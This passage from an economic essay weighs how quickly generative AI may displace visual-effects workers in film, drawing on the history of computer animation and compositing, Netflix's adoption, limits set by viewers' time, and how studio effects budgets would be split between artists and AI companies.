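The history of film partly supports the argument that adoption is slow. Levoy's program could colour drawings by 1978, and Disney released its first fully computer-painted feature in 1990. Porter and Duff published their compositing rules in 1984, nine years before ILM retired its optical printers. But the price of computers caused much of that delay, and studios can now rent whatever computing they need. Netflix took 15 months to go from its first AI-generated final footage to using generative AI on about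 300 titles. Many of those uses may be small, but nothing in the earlier record spread that fast.

The partial tool is the better model for films already in production, because people still supervise, combine and correct what the software makes, and crews and contracts are already in place. The bureau's 2035 forecast of 51,800 jobs is reasonable only if AI remains a partial tool for most of the decade, which is a risky assumption given how quickly AI has advanced in the past year.

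### Viewers' time and studios' budgets

Even if a tool does only part of the work, someone has to buy the extra output. Americans watched an average of 2.7 hours of television a day in 2016, according to Zilberman, and ten times that would be 27 hours a day. Cinemas in the United States and Canada showed 718 new films that year, and ten times as many would be about 20 a day.

Studios have got around this limit before by putting more work into each shot. Cheaper effects could also reach productions that never had them, and series with budgets like that of *El Eternauta* far outnumber *Avengers* films. Their demand for effects may rise considerably as prices fall, but productions that turn to AI because they can't afford artists will not hire many of them.

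Studios' budgets also limit employment, though less than they might seem to. If studios spend a fixed sum on effects, halving the price of a shot doubles the number they buy (an elasticity of exactly 1), and employment stays level as long as the whole sum goes to wages. But AI companies charge for their systems, so some of the money would go to them. If they received a third of the budget, a third less would be left to pay artists, however many shots the studios got.
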